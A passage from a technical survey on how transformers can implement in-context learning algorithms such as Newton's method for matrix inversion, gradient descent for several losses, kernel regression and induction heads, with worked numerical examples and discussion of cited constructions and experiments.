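In the one-dimensional problem from the first section, with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and $\lambda=1$, the inverse starts at 1. The first example changes it to $1-\frac{1}{2}=\frac12$, and the second changes it to $\frac12-\frac{1}{3}=\frac16$. The sum of $x_iy_i$ is 10, so the weight is $10/6$, which is the ridge estimate. The algorithm needs no learning rate and finishes after the last example.

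Theorem 2 again covers a single update. It shows that a constant number of layers can compute

$$w' = (\lambda I+x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_iy_i ,$$

which is ridge regression on one example. The width is of order $d^2$ because a token has to store a whole $d\times d$ matrix. Ridge regression on $n$ examples requires stacking $n$ such blocks, which Akyürek and colleagues describe as a straightforward extension.

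The update for each example takes about a dozen instructions, so if each instruction takes one layer, such a stack would need roughly 500 layers for 40 examples. The model that Garg and colleagues trained on prompts of this length had 12 layers. The stack would also be wider than trained models seem to need, since Akyürek and colleagues found models with vectors of length 32 that came close to ridge regression in 16 dimensions.

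### Inverting by multiplication

The Newton iteration computes an inverse without dividing. To find $1/a$ for a positive number $a$, it starts from a guess $m_0$ and repeats

$$m_{k+1} = m_k(2-a\,m_k).$$

This is Newton's root-finding method applied to the equation $1/m-a=0$. The table shows what happens for $a=4$ and $m_0=0.1$.

| Iteration | Estimate of 1/4 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
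| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.2176 | 0.1296 |
| 3 | 0.2458 | 0.0168 |
| 4 | 0.2499 | 0.0003 |

The relative error is $1-a\,m_k$, and each iteration squares it:

$$1-a\,m_{k+1} = 1-2a\,m_k+a^2m_k^2 = (1-a\,m_k)^2 .$$

Squaring makes little difference while the error is close to 1, but it quickly shrinks a small error. The method fails if the first error is larger than 1 in size, so the first guess here must lie between 0 and 0.5. A first guess of 0.6 has an error of $-1.4$, which becomes 1.96 after one iteration and keeps growing.

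The same formula works for matrices. Write $S=X^\top X$ and let $M_k$ be the current estimate of its inverse. The iteration and the resulting weights are

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k = M_kX^\top y .$$

The iteration can start from $M_0=\alpha S$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and $2/\lambda_{\max}^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. It then treats each eigenvalue of $S$ separately, just as in the scalar case. If the examples don't determine $w$, some eigenvalues are zero. The estimate stays at zero in those directions, so the method converges to the shortest weight vector that fits. For ridge regression, the iteration inverts $S+\lambda I$ instead of $S$.

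### How many steps?

The number of steps depends on the condition number $\kappa$ of $S$ and on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ that one wants. Suppose gradient descent uses the learning rate that removes all error in the steepest direction at once. In the flattest direction, each step then multiplies the error by $1-1/\kappa$. The Newton iteration with $\alpha=1/\lambda_{\max}^2$ starts with an error of $1-1/\kappa^2$ in that direction and squares it each time. The errors after $k$ steps are therefore

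$$\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{k}\quad\text{for gradient descent},\qquad \left(1-\frac1{\kappa^2}\right)^{2^k}\quad\text{for Newton}.$$

For large $\kappa$, gradient descent needs about $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, and Newton needs about $2\log_2\kappa+\log_2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The table gives the exact numbers for a few cases.

| $\kappa$ | Gradient steps, $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ | Newton iterations, $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ | Gradient steps, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | Newton iterations, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ |
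|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 10 | 132 | 11 |
| 100 | 688 | 17 | 1,375 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 6,905 | 23 | 13,809 | 24 |

Gradient descent needs twice as many iterations to reach six correct digits as to reach three, while Newton's method needs only one more. Newton's method uses most of its iterations to bring the initial error down from nearly 1.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference in speed between gradient descent and Newton's method to the powers of $S$ that each produces. The highest power in the estimate is of order $k$ after $k$ gradient steps, but $2^{k+1}-1$ after $k$ Newton iterations, because each Newton iteration multiplies the previous estimate by itself. GD++ is similarly fast because its powers compound in the same way. On 20-dimensional inputs with variance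 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, whereas a trained 12-layer transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

### One layer for each Newton iteration

Fu and colleagues need only one layer for each Newton iteration, while an earlier construction used 13. They do this by storing the input $x_j$ and the product $M_kx_j$ in token $j$ instead of the matrix $M_k$, so a width of order $d$ is enough.

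Let the query vector come from $x_i$, multiplied by $-\frac n2$, and let both the key and the value be $M_kx_j$. Attention that divides its sum by $n$ then adds

$$-\frac12\sum_{j=1}^n M_kx_j\,(M_kx_j)^\top x_i = -\frac12 M_kSM_kx_i$$

to the product stored in token $i$, since $M_k$ is symmetric. The feed-forward network doubles the result, which gives $(2M_k-M_kSM_k)x_i=M_{k+1}x_i$. Every token is then ready for the next iteration.

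This calculation needs scores that can be negative, but Fu and colleagues use ReLU attention, whose scores can't be. Two heads together can represent a signed score $t$, because $t=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. Their proof sketch gives both heads the same values, which would produce $|t|$, so the second head's values need a minus sign. The full network has $k+8$ layers for $k$ iterations: three to set up the starting estimate, one for each iteration, and five to combine the products with the labels and the query, using the instructions of Akyürek and colleagues.

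Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, use linear attention and store the matrix differently. They spread $M_k$ over the first $d$ tokens, one column in each, and do the same with $S$ and the identity matrix. One head then computes $-M_kSM_k$ and another copies $M_k$. The residual addition supplies a second copy:

$$\underbrace{M_k}_{\text{residual}}+\underbrace{M_k}_{\text{head 2}}-\underbrace{M_kSM_k}_{\text{head 1}} = M_{k+1}.$$

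Each iteration takes one layer because $S$ is symmetric; for other matrices the construction needs two. The whole network has $k+3$ layers, two heads per layer and a width of $4d+3$. One of the three extra layers computes $S$, and the other two bring in the labels and the query. The computation is exact except for the error from stopping after $k$ iterations. The prompt format is less natural than the earlier ones because the input must include the columns of the identity matrix and spread the query's coordinates over $d$ tokens.

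According to Giannou and colleagues, Newton's method is faster than gradient descent but needs more memory. It has to store both $S$ and the current estimate, while gradient descent can update its weights without storing $S$.

Even the Newton iteration doesn't use the full capacity of linear attention. Each layer multiplies three quantities computed from its input, so it can triple the highest power of $S$. Two layers can reach the ninth power, while two Newton iterations reach the seventh. A third-order variant, which cubes the error instead of squaring it, reaches the seventeenth power in two iterations, so two layers can't compute it. When Giannou and colleagues trained linear-attention models with one to six layers, the predictions fell between those of Newton's method and the third-order variant. This held only for inputs within the training range, outside which the models no longer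 behaved like linear functions.

### Logistic regression

Giannou and colleagues also apply Newton's method to logistic regression, where the labels are $1$ or $-1$. The goal is to minimize

$$f(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+e^{-y_iw^\top x_i}\right)+\frac\mu2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Newton's method for minimizing a function uses its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$w\leftarrow w - s(w)\,\big[\nabla^2f(w)\big]^{-1}\nabla f(w).$$

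The factor $s(w)$ shortens the steps when $w$ is far from the minimum. For squared error, the Hessian is $S/n$ for every $w$, so a single inversion solves the problem. In logistic regression, the Hessian changes with $w$, so each step requires a new inversion. The transformer therefore has to run the matrix iteration inside every step of the outer method.

It also has to compute functions that linear attention can't produce, such as the probability the model assigns to each label and the factor $s(w)$. ReLU feed-forward networks approximate these, which means that each step carries some error $e$. One step takes $11+2k$ layers, where $k$ is the number of inner iterations and satisfies

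$$k\le 2\log\kappa_f+\log\log\frac{(1+\mu)^3}{e^2\mu^2}.$$

Here $\kappa_f$ is the largest condition number the Hessian can have. If every input has norm at most 1 and $e$ is small enough, the number of outer steps grows only with $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy of the loss.

The theorem bounds the width by a multiple of $d/e^4$, where $e$ is the error per step, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. The theorem also only guarantees that the final weights lie within a distance of order $\sqrt e$ of the minimum. To bring that distance down to 0.1, $e$ must be of order 0.01, which puts a factor of $10^8$ into the bound. The theorem therefore proves that some finite transformer can carry out the approximation, but gives little indication of how large it needs to be. In a test with five-dimensional inputs, trained transformers approximated Newton's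 method with far fewer layers than the construction uses.

### Division by layer normalization

In simple regression, which fits a straight line to one input variable, the exact solution needs only one division. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the means of the inputs and labels in the prompt, $V$ the variance of the inputs, and $C$ the covariance of inputs and labels. The least-squares prediction at a query $u$ is

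$$\hat y(u)=\bar y+\frac CV\,(u-\bar x).$$

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, computes this with two layers of linear attention, two heads per layer and vectors of length 4. The first layer subtracts the means from every token. The query's label slot started at 0, so it now holds $-\bar y$. In the second layer, the two heads together produce the following vector for the query:

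$$\big(V,\;\; \delta\,C(u-\bar x),\;\; -\delta\,C(u-\bar x),\;\; -V\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny fixed number. The mean of these entries is zero and their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$. Layer normalization therefore divides the two middle entries by $V$, up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, as in the divide instruction. The residual addition puts the third entry into the label slot.

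For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query 3, the means are 1.5 and 3, $V$ is 0.25 and $C$ is 0.5. The third entry is $-0.75\delta$ before normalization and $-3\sqrt2\,\delta$ after it. In units of $\sqrt2\,\delta$, the label slot goes from $-3$ to $-6$. The output weights reverse the sign and undo the scaling, which gives the least-squares answer of 6.

This example ignores the query token's contribution to the attention sums, which distorts the means and the variance. Because of this distortion, the first version of the construction is accurate only when the prompt has many examples. A follow-up, Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), removed this restriction by masking the query out of the sums. Both versions need $\delta$ to be extremely small, which forces some weights to be close to zero and others to be huge.

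Hagiwara then trained networks of this size on prompts with 50 noisy examples, ten times for each version. The training target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty on some of the weights pushed unneeded ones toward zero. If a trained network divides as the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalization should rise and fall with $1/V$ across prompts.

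Without the mask, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. The run with the lowest test error had a correlation of 0.51, so Hagiwara concludes that the same small network can also solve the task in some other way. With the mask, the correlation again exceeded 0.9 in two runs, at 0.967 and 0.989. The run with 0.967 was also the most accurate, with an average squared error of 0.000058.

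Hagiwara also fitted that run's output with ten candidate terms. The three terms of the least-squares formula received coefficients within 0.3% of their correct values, and the others were close to zero. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any network with such a small error would give nearly the same coefficients. The source of the terms is more informative. The construction puts the whole answer in the query's slot, but in the trained network this slot supplied the slope of the line, while much of the intercept came from the slots of the 50 examples. Hagiwara attributes the difference to the many equivalent ways of setting the weights.

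Gradient descent could have produced an equally small error, since four steps on the slope alone reached 0.000061 with the best of five learning rates. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few for that many steps, and that the network's small size may lead it to the exact formula. A fixed learning rate works so well here partly because the 50 inputs come from a standard normal distribution, so $V$ is usually close to 1. With inputs twice as large, the formula would still be correct but the same gradient steps would overshoot, so such prompts would better test which method a trained network uses.

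## Can constructions go beyond linear regression?

Squared error suits attention because its derivative is a residual, which a head can compute by subtraction. Most other losses have nonlinear derivatives, and most functions worth learning are not linear in their inputs. Bai and colleagues approximate nonlinear derivatives with sums of ReLU attention heads. They also build transformers that select a learning algorithm to suit the data in the prompt. To learn nonlinear functions, a network can either compute features of the inputs before attention or compare inputs through the nonlinearity inside attention.

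### A gradient step for almost any loss

Let $\ell(s,y)$ be the loss for predicting $s=w^\top x$ when the label is $y$, and let $g(s,y)$ be its derivative with respect to $s$. A gradient step on the average loss is then

$$w \leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n g(w^\top x_j,\,y_j)\,x_j .$$

Changing the loss changes only the number $g$ that multiplies each input. For squared error, $g=s-y$. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, $g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}-y$, which is the predicted probability minus the label.

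Bai and colleagues approximate $g$ by a weighted sum of ReLU functions:

$$g(s,y)\approx\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_m s+b_m y+d_m).$$

ReLU networks are universal approximators for the same reason that this works: enough straight pieces can follow any smooth curve over a bounded range. For the logistic derivative, three pieces already give a rough fit:

$$g(s,y)\approx\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac s4+\tfrac12\right)-\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac s4-\tfrac12\right)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y).$$

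The first two terms approximate the S-shaped probability curve with a sloping line that flattens at 0 and 1. The error is at most 0.12, and adding more terms reduces it.

One attention head computes each ReLU term. Every token stores a copy of the current weights $w$ next to its input and label, so the token vectors are a few times longer than $d$. In head $m$, the query contains $a_m w$, $b_m$ and $d_m$, and the key contains $x_j$, $y_j$ and 1. Their dot product is $a_m w^\top x_j+b_m y_j+d_m$, and ReLU attention applies the ReLU to it. The value is $-\eta c_m x_j$, up to a factor that corrects for the number of tokens. The head weights each value by its ReLU score and adds the sum to the slot for $w$. An extra marker makes the query token's score negative, so the ReLU removes that token from the sum. Together, the $M$ heads take one approximate gradient step. Every token computes the same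 update, so all copies of $w$ stay equal.

Repeating this layer $L$ times gives $L$ steps. One more layer, with two heads, computes $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ and writes it into the label slot, for $L+1$ layers in total. For squared error, two heads compute the step exactly, using the same ReLU identity as the Newton construction.

### How errors accumulate

If the ReLU sum is always within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ and no input has norm greater than $B_x$, a single layer's update differs from the true gradient step by at most $\varepsilon\eta B_x$. The next layer starts from slightly wrong weights, and its step could in principle magnify the error.

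For a smooth convex loss it can't. Take two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$, and let $T(w)=w-\eta\nabla f(w)$ be an exact gradient step on a convex loss $f$ whose curvature is at most $\beta$. Then

$$\lVert T(w)-T(w')\rVert^2\le\lVert w-w'\rVert^2-\eta\left(\tfrac2\beta-\eta\right)\lVert\nabla f(w)-\nabla f(w')\rVert^2 .$$

If $\eta\le 2/\beta$, the last term cannot increase the distance, so a gradient step never moves two points further apart. Old errors stay the same or shrink, and each layer adds at most one new error. After $\ell$ layers the stored weights $\hat w_\ell$ therefore satisfy

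$$\lVert\hat w_\ell-w_\ell\rVert\le\ell\,\varepsilon\,\eta B_x ,$$

where $w_\ell$ is the result of exact gradient descent. The proof also has to keep the stored weights within the range where the ReLU approximation holds. Bai and colleagues ensure this by requiring $\varepsilon$ to be small compared with $1/L$. When the loss curves upward in every direction, each step actually shrinks old errors by a fixed factor, and the total stays bounded however many layers there are.

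The argument breaks down for a two-layer neural network, whose prediction has the form

$$\sum_{k}u_k\,r(v_k^\top x),$$

with a nonlinear function $r$ and both $u_k$ and $v_k$ to be learned. The loss of such a network is generally not convex. Where it curves downward with curvature $-c$, a gradient step multiplies a small difference between two weight vectors by $1+\eta c$. With $\eta c=0.1$, fifty steps would turn an error of $\delta$ per step into a total of about $1{,}160\,\delta$, compared with at most $50\,\delta$ in the convex case.

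Bai and colleagues still construct a transformer with $2L$ layers that takes $L$ approximate gradient steps on a two-layer network. Each step is about as accurate as in the convex case, but the bound on the distance from the exact path grows exponentially with $L$. A path that drifts from exact gradient descent can still lead to a good fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. It therefore only partly explains why the transformers of Garg and colleagues could match trained neural networks.

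### Ridge regression, logistic regression and the Lasso

Ridge regression needs one more head than least squares, to subtract $\eta\lambda w$ at each step. The Lasso needs a different addition because its penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, has no derivative where a weight is zero. The standard remedy is proximal gradient descent, which moves every weight toward zero by $\eta\lambda$ after each ordinary gradient step, stopping at zero. With $\eta\lambda=0.1$, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of $-0.04$ becomes 0. A feed-forward layer can compute this shrinkage exactly, because the new weight is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w-\eta\lambda)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w-\eta\lambda)$.

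In the table below, $\kappa$ is the condition number of the loss including any ridge penalty, $\beta$ bounds the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$, and the solution has length at most $B_w/2$. The last column gives the number of layers for $\kappa=10$, $\beta=1$, $B_x=1$, $B_w=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$.

| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer | What is within $\varepsilon$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
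| Ridge regression | $\lceil 2\kappa\ln\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\rceil+1$ | at most 3 | prediction | 140 |
| Logistic regression | $\lceil 2\kappa\ln\frac{B_xB_w}{4\varepsilon}\rceil+1$ | order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms | predicted probability | 126 |
| Lasso | $\lceil \beta B_w^2/\varepsilon\rceil+1$ | at most 2 | loss, compared with its minimum | 4,001 |

Akyürek and colleagues showed how to build ridge regression from simple instructions but gave no explicit error bound for the whole computation. The bound here holds for every prompt that meets the conditions on eigenvalues and length. It is still a bound for gradient descent, so it grows with $\kappa$, whereas a bound for the Newton iteration would grow with $\log\kappa$.

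The number of heads for logistic regression includes a factor of a million when $\varepsilon=0.001$. Much of this comes from the proof's use of a general approximation theorem for smooth functions of two variables. The logistic derivative is simpler because it is a function of $s$ alone, minus $y$. Fifty-six straight pieces of equal width between $-8$ and $8$ approximate the probability curve to within 0.001, so a construction designed for this loss could use far fewer heads.

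Bai and colleagues also prove bounds on these transformers' error in predicting new labels. For linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order $d\sigma^2/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any method can achieve. When only $k$ coefficients are nonzero, the Lasso construction replaces $d$ in this bound with roughly $k\log d$, so it can learn from far fewer examples than there are coefficients. For logistic regression, the excess error is of order $d/n$, using on the order of $\log n$ layers and $d^3n$ heads. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, $d^3n$ is 320,000.

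Existence proofs of this kind can also help bound the error of trained transformers. If some transformer of a given size has low error, then the transformer of that size with the lowest error on enough training prompts will also do well on new prompts. For logistic regression, the extra error from having only $N$ training prompts is of order $\sqrt{d^5n/N}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing this to 0.1 would take about 13 billion prompts when $d=20$ and $n=40$. For linear regression, the corresponding term is $\sqrt{\kappa^2d^2/N}$, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 4 million prompts when $d=20$ and $\kappa=10$. Both results assume that training finds the best weights of that size. They also concern only predictions, so the best weights may implement a different algorithm from the one in the proof.

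### Testing the data before fitting

Bai and colleagues build a transformer that looks at the labels to decide between linear and logistic regression, as a statistician would. It computes the average of $\psi(y_i)$ over the examples, where $\psi$ equals 1 at the labels 0 and 1, falls to zero within a small distance of each, and is zero everywhere else. The average is 1 if all labels are 0 or 1, and close to zero if the labels vary continuously, because few of them then land near 0 or 1.

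A single attention layer with six heads computes this average exactly. It uses six heads because $\psi$ has two triangular peaks, each a sum of three ReLU functions. The complete transformer approximates the prediction of logistic regression on binary labels and, with high probability, that of least squares on continuous labels. Its depth grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The same approach lets the transformer test whether inputs and labels are correlated at all and predict only when the signal is strong enough.

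This test works because the label format identifies the task. The labels' noise level is harder to read off directly, but it determines how strong the ridge regression penalty should be.

### Validating several fitted models

Another construction selects among several algorithms. The prompt marks some examples for training and the rest for validation. The transformer runs $J$ algorithms in parallel on the training examples, using separate heads, so the number of heads grows with $J$ but the depth does not. Three more layers compute each resulting model's loss on the validation examples and combine the best models into one prediction.

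For example, suppose the training examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, as in the first section, and the held-out example is $(3,5.4)$. Least squares predicts 6, with a squared error of 0.36, and ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ predicts 5, with a squared error of 0.16. Ridge has the smaller error, so the transformer uses the ridge estimate for the query.

The construction outputs a weighted average of the models whose validation loss is within a small margin $\gamma$ of the lowest. It averages because a network built from ReLU functions is continuous in its input, so it can't jump from one model to another when their losses cross. For a convex loss, the expected loss of this average exceeds that of the best model by at most $\gamma$ plus the largest gap between any model's validation loss and its expected loss. Holding out examples for validation leaves fewer for fitting the models.

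Bai and colleagues apply this to linear regression in which each prompt has one of $J$ noise levels. If the level were known, ridge regression with the matching penalty would be optimal. When it is unknown, the best predictor mixes $J$ ridge estimates, and the mixing weights depend on the examples in a complicated way. The transformer validates $J$ ridge models instead of computing those mixing weights, and still comes within an error of order $(\log J/n)^{1/3}$ of the optimum, using on the order of $\log n$ layers.

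That rate is slow, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for prompts of 20 examples. With two noise levels and prompts of that length, the expression is about 0.33 even before its unknown constant is included. For comparison, noise at a level of 0.5 alone contributes 0.125 to the loss, which is defined as half the squared error.

### One transformer, two noise levels

Trained transformers did much better than that. Bai and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer with softmax attention on 20-dimensional linear regression. The noise in each prompt had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, which was not given in the prompt. With 20 examples, the best ridge penalty for the noisier prompts is 25 times as large as for the others.

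The trained model came close to the best possible error at both noise levels for every number of examples tested, up to 40. With 20 examples, it beat ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. Models trained on only one noise level did nearly as well as possible on that level but worse on the other. A 12-layer model that used the constructions' ReLU attention and was trained on four noise levels, from 0.1 to 1, gave similar results at the same two levels.

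They repeated the experiment with regression and classification in place of the noise levels. A single model matched least squares on linear regression and matched logistic regression on binary labels. Training on one task at a time also worked well, except on sparse regression, where the model beat least squares but did worse than the Lasso with the best penalty.

These results show that a trained model adapts its predictions to the kind of data in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that it selects among algorithms. A model could estimate the noise from how badly a first fit misses the labels and then adjust a single penalty, without held-out examples or a list of candidates. The exact optimal predictor is a single formula that also adapts to the noise. Bai and colleagues claim only that their model must be selecting algorithms "to some extent", and they leave its internal workings to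 future research.

Another reason for caution is that the architecture in these constructions lets tokens read from later ones. Bai and colleagues explain how to adapt the basic algorithms and the label test, but not validation, to GPT-type models.

### Gradient descent on features

All of the algorithms built for convex losses still use the inputs only through $w^\top x$. Von Oswald and colleagues remove this restriction in their Proposition 2 by placing a feed-forward network before the attention layer. The network turns each input $x$ into a vector of features $m(x)$, and attention then takes a gradient step on

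$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(w^\top m(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 .$$

The proof needs nothing new, because the attention layer receives features where it used to receive inputs. A small example shows the benefit. Take the one-dimensional examples $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The best linear fit through the origin has $w=0$ and predicts 0 everywhere. Suppose a feed-forward layer supplies the features $(x,|x|)$, which it can do because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. One gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$ then gives

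$$w=\tfrac12\big[(-1,1)+(1,1)\big]=(0,1),$$

so the model predicts $|x|$ and fits both examples.

In this construction, training fixes the features and the prompt determines only their weights. The transformer can therefore learn any function that is a weighted sum of its features, but it can't form new features for an unusual prompt. The two-layer network construction of Bai and colleagues adapts the features to the prompt, which makes its loss nonconvex.

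Von Oswald and colleagues tested their idea on sine waves. Each prompt held 10 points of a curve $y=a\sin(x+\rho)$, with a fresh amplitude $a$ and phase $\rho$. The task looks strongly nonlinear, but a standard identity gives

$$a\sin(x+\rho)=(a\cos\rho)\sin x+(a\sin\rho)\cos x ,$$

so it becomes linear regression with two unknown weights once the network has learned to compute $\sin x$ and $\cos x$.

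Their model embedded each token in 40 dimensions and passed it through a feed-forward network with 160 hidden units, then through one layer of linear attention. They compared it with a control model whose attention weights were fixed to the gradient-descent construction and whose earlier layers were trained. The two models reached the same loss and produced very similar curves, both before and after the attention layer. Part of this similarity may be because both feed-forward networks started from the same random weights. Unlike in Proposition 2, the feed-forward network processed labels along with inputs, so an example's features could depend on its label.

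### Attention as a kernel

A gradient step on features depends on them only through the dot products $m(x_j)^\top m(x)$. A function $k(x,x')$ that equals such a dot product, possibly with infinitely many features, is called a kernel. If attention can compute $k$ directly from the inputs, the tokens don't need to contain the features.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, use the nonlinearity of attention for this purpose. Their construction has the same form as the one for linear regression, with label slots that hold residuals, but the score between two tokens is $k(x_j,x_i)$ instead of $x_j^\top x_i$. The layer then changes the predicted function $f$ by

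$$f_{\ell+1}(x)=f_\ell(x)+r\sum_{j=1}^n\big(y_j-f_\ell(x_j)\big)\,k(x_j,x),$$

where $r$ is the step size. This is functional gradient descent, which takes the gradient with respect to the function itself rather than a finite list of weights. At each step, every example corrects $f$ in proportion to its own residual, and the kernel determines how far the correction spreads to other inputs. With $k(x,x')=x^\top x'$, the rule reduces to ordinary gradient descent for linear regression.

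The exponential kernel $k(x,x')=e^{x^\top x'}$ is of particular interest because softmax attention computes the same exponentials. Take three examples on the unit circle:

$$x_1=(1,0),\;y_1=1;\qquad x_2=(0,1),\;y_2=0;\qquad x_3=(-1,0),\;y_3=1 .$$

The labels equal the square of the first coordinate. Linear regression is useless here, since the first and third examples cancel and the prediction is 0 everywhere. For the query $(0.6,0.8)$, the kernel values with the three examples are $e^{0.6}=1.82$, $e^{0.8}=2.23$ and $e^{-0.6}=0.55$. Starting from $f_0=0$ with $r=0.25$, the first layer predicts

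$$0.25\,(1\times1.82+0\times2.23+1\times0.55)=0.593 .$$

The second example has not contributed yet because its residual was zero. But after this layer, the model predicts 0.5 for it instead of 0, so its residual is $-0.5$ and the next layer lowers predictions near this example.

| Layers | $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_3)$ | $f(x_2)$ | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.593 |
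| 2 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.402 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.316 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.312 |

The target is the square of the query's first coordinate, 0.36. The model's prediction is slightly off because many functions pass through the three examples, and the kernel determines which one the model approaches.

Cheng and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal when the kernel matches the data. They assume that the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by $k$. Write $\mathbf K$ for the matrix of kernel values between examples and $\mathbf k$ for the vector of kernel values with the query. The residuals after $\ell$ layers are $(I-r\mathbf K)^\ell y$. If $\mathbf K$ is invertible and $r$ is less than 2 divided by its largest eigenvalue, adding up the contributions of all layers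 gives

$$r\,\mathbf k^\top\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}(I-r\mathbf K)^\ell y=\mathbf k^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y ,$$

which is the mean of the query's label given the examples and therefore the best prediction under squared error. The result holds in the limit of many layers, so another nonlinearity may do better in a shallow network.

Softmax attention is close to this construction, but its normalizing sum differs from query to query. A single softmax layer with $r=1$ performs kernel smoothing, a classical method that predicts a weighted average of the labels, and gives 0.516 in the example above. With more layers, softmax attention also approaches a perfect fit to all three examples, but its prediction for the query approaches 0.277 rather than 0.312. The normalization thus changes the function the network learns, even when the fit to the examples is perfect.

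To see which nonlinearity works best in practice, Cheng and colleagues trained transformers with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on labels generated with linear, ReLU and exponential functions. Excluding softmax, the attention that matched the labels generally had the lowest error. But for exponential labels and three layers, softmax did better than exponential attention when the prompt had six or more examples. Exponential attention caught up as the number of layers grew, and with only six examples it was best at five or more layers. They conjecture that softmax attention makes faster progress per layer but uses the examples less efficiently.

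A transformer can also combine heads with different nonlinearities, since a sum of kernels is again a kernel. Cheng and colleagues generated labels from a kernel that was linear in two coordinates and exponential in three others. A model with one linear and one exponential head beat models with only one of these heads. It also matched the better single-head model on purely linear and purely exponential data. Cheng and colleagues trained the model separately for each kind of data, whereas in the noise experiment of Bai and colleagues, the same weights had to handle both kinds of prompt.

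## What if the prompt is not a list of labelled pairs?

Most of the constructions so far put each input in the same token as its label. Text is a sequence of single tokens, none of them marked as an input or a label, so a transformer that learns from text has to form the pairs itself. One attention layer can do this by copying information between neighboring tokens. Later layers can then use these pairs to match, count or fit a regression.

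### Copying labels next to inputs

In Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues, inputs and labels take turns in the prompt: $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2,\dots$ Write $c_i$ for the content of token $i$, padded with zeros to a common length, and $p_i$ for a unit vector that encodes its position. The token is then $h_i=(c_i,p_i)$. Let $M$ be the matrix that moves every position forward by one, so that $Mp_i=p_{i+1}$ and $M^\top p_i=p_{i-1}$. One head of linear attention can do the copying with $P=I$ and

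$$W_K=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&M\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\I&-M^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $p_j^\top Mp_i$, which is 1 if $j=i+1$ and 0 otherwise. Token $i$ therefore receives only the value of its successor, $(0,\;c_{i+1}-p_i)$, and becomes

$$(c_i,\;p_i+c_{i+1}-p_i)=(c_i,\,c_{i+1}).$$

The label replaces the position code, so each input now has its label beside it. The label tokens change too, and $y_1$ ends up next to $x_2$, a meaningless pair. A second head can erase these tokens. In a model that can't attend to later tokens, each label token has to copy the input before it instead, which only requires swapping $M$ and $M^\top$.

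The proposition also covers softmax attention, but softmax needs larger scores. In a prompt of 21 tokens, a score of 1 for the successor and 0 for the other twenty tokens gives the successor a weight of only 0.12. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that weight to 0.999.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on such alternating prompts. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and it needed about ten times as much training as a model given ready-made pairs. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. This would be expected if the first layer copies tokens and the second takes a gradient step.

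Training succeeded only with softmax attention in the first layer. It failed with linear attention in both layers, although Proposition 3 proves that suitable linear weights exist. The expressibility claim therefore holds, but the claim that training on the task produces such weights has no support, though another training method might still find them.

### An induction head in two layers

An induction head copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so each token serves as an input and the next token as its label. Its first layer is the copying layer described above, but it copies in the opposite direction.

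For a vocabulary of $S$ symbols, let $e_x$ be the vector with a 1 in the place of symbol $x$ and zeros elsewhere. Give each token four blocks: its own symbol, the previous symbol, a prediction and its position. The second and third blocks start at zero. Two softmax heads then suffice:

- In layer 1, the score is $\beta$ if token $j$ comes immediately before token $i$, and 0 otherwise. The head copies the symbol of token $j$ into the second block of token $i$.
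- In layer 2, the score is $\beta$ if the second block of token $j$ matches the first block of token $i$, and 0 otherwise. The head copies the symbol of token $j$ into the third block of token $i$.

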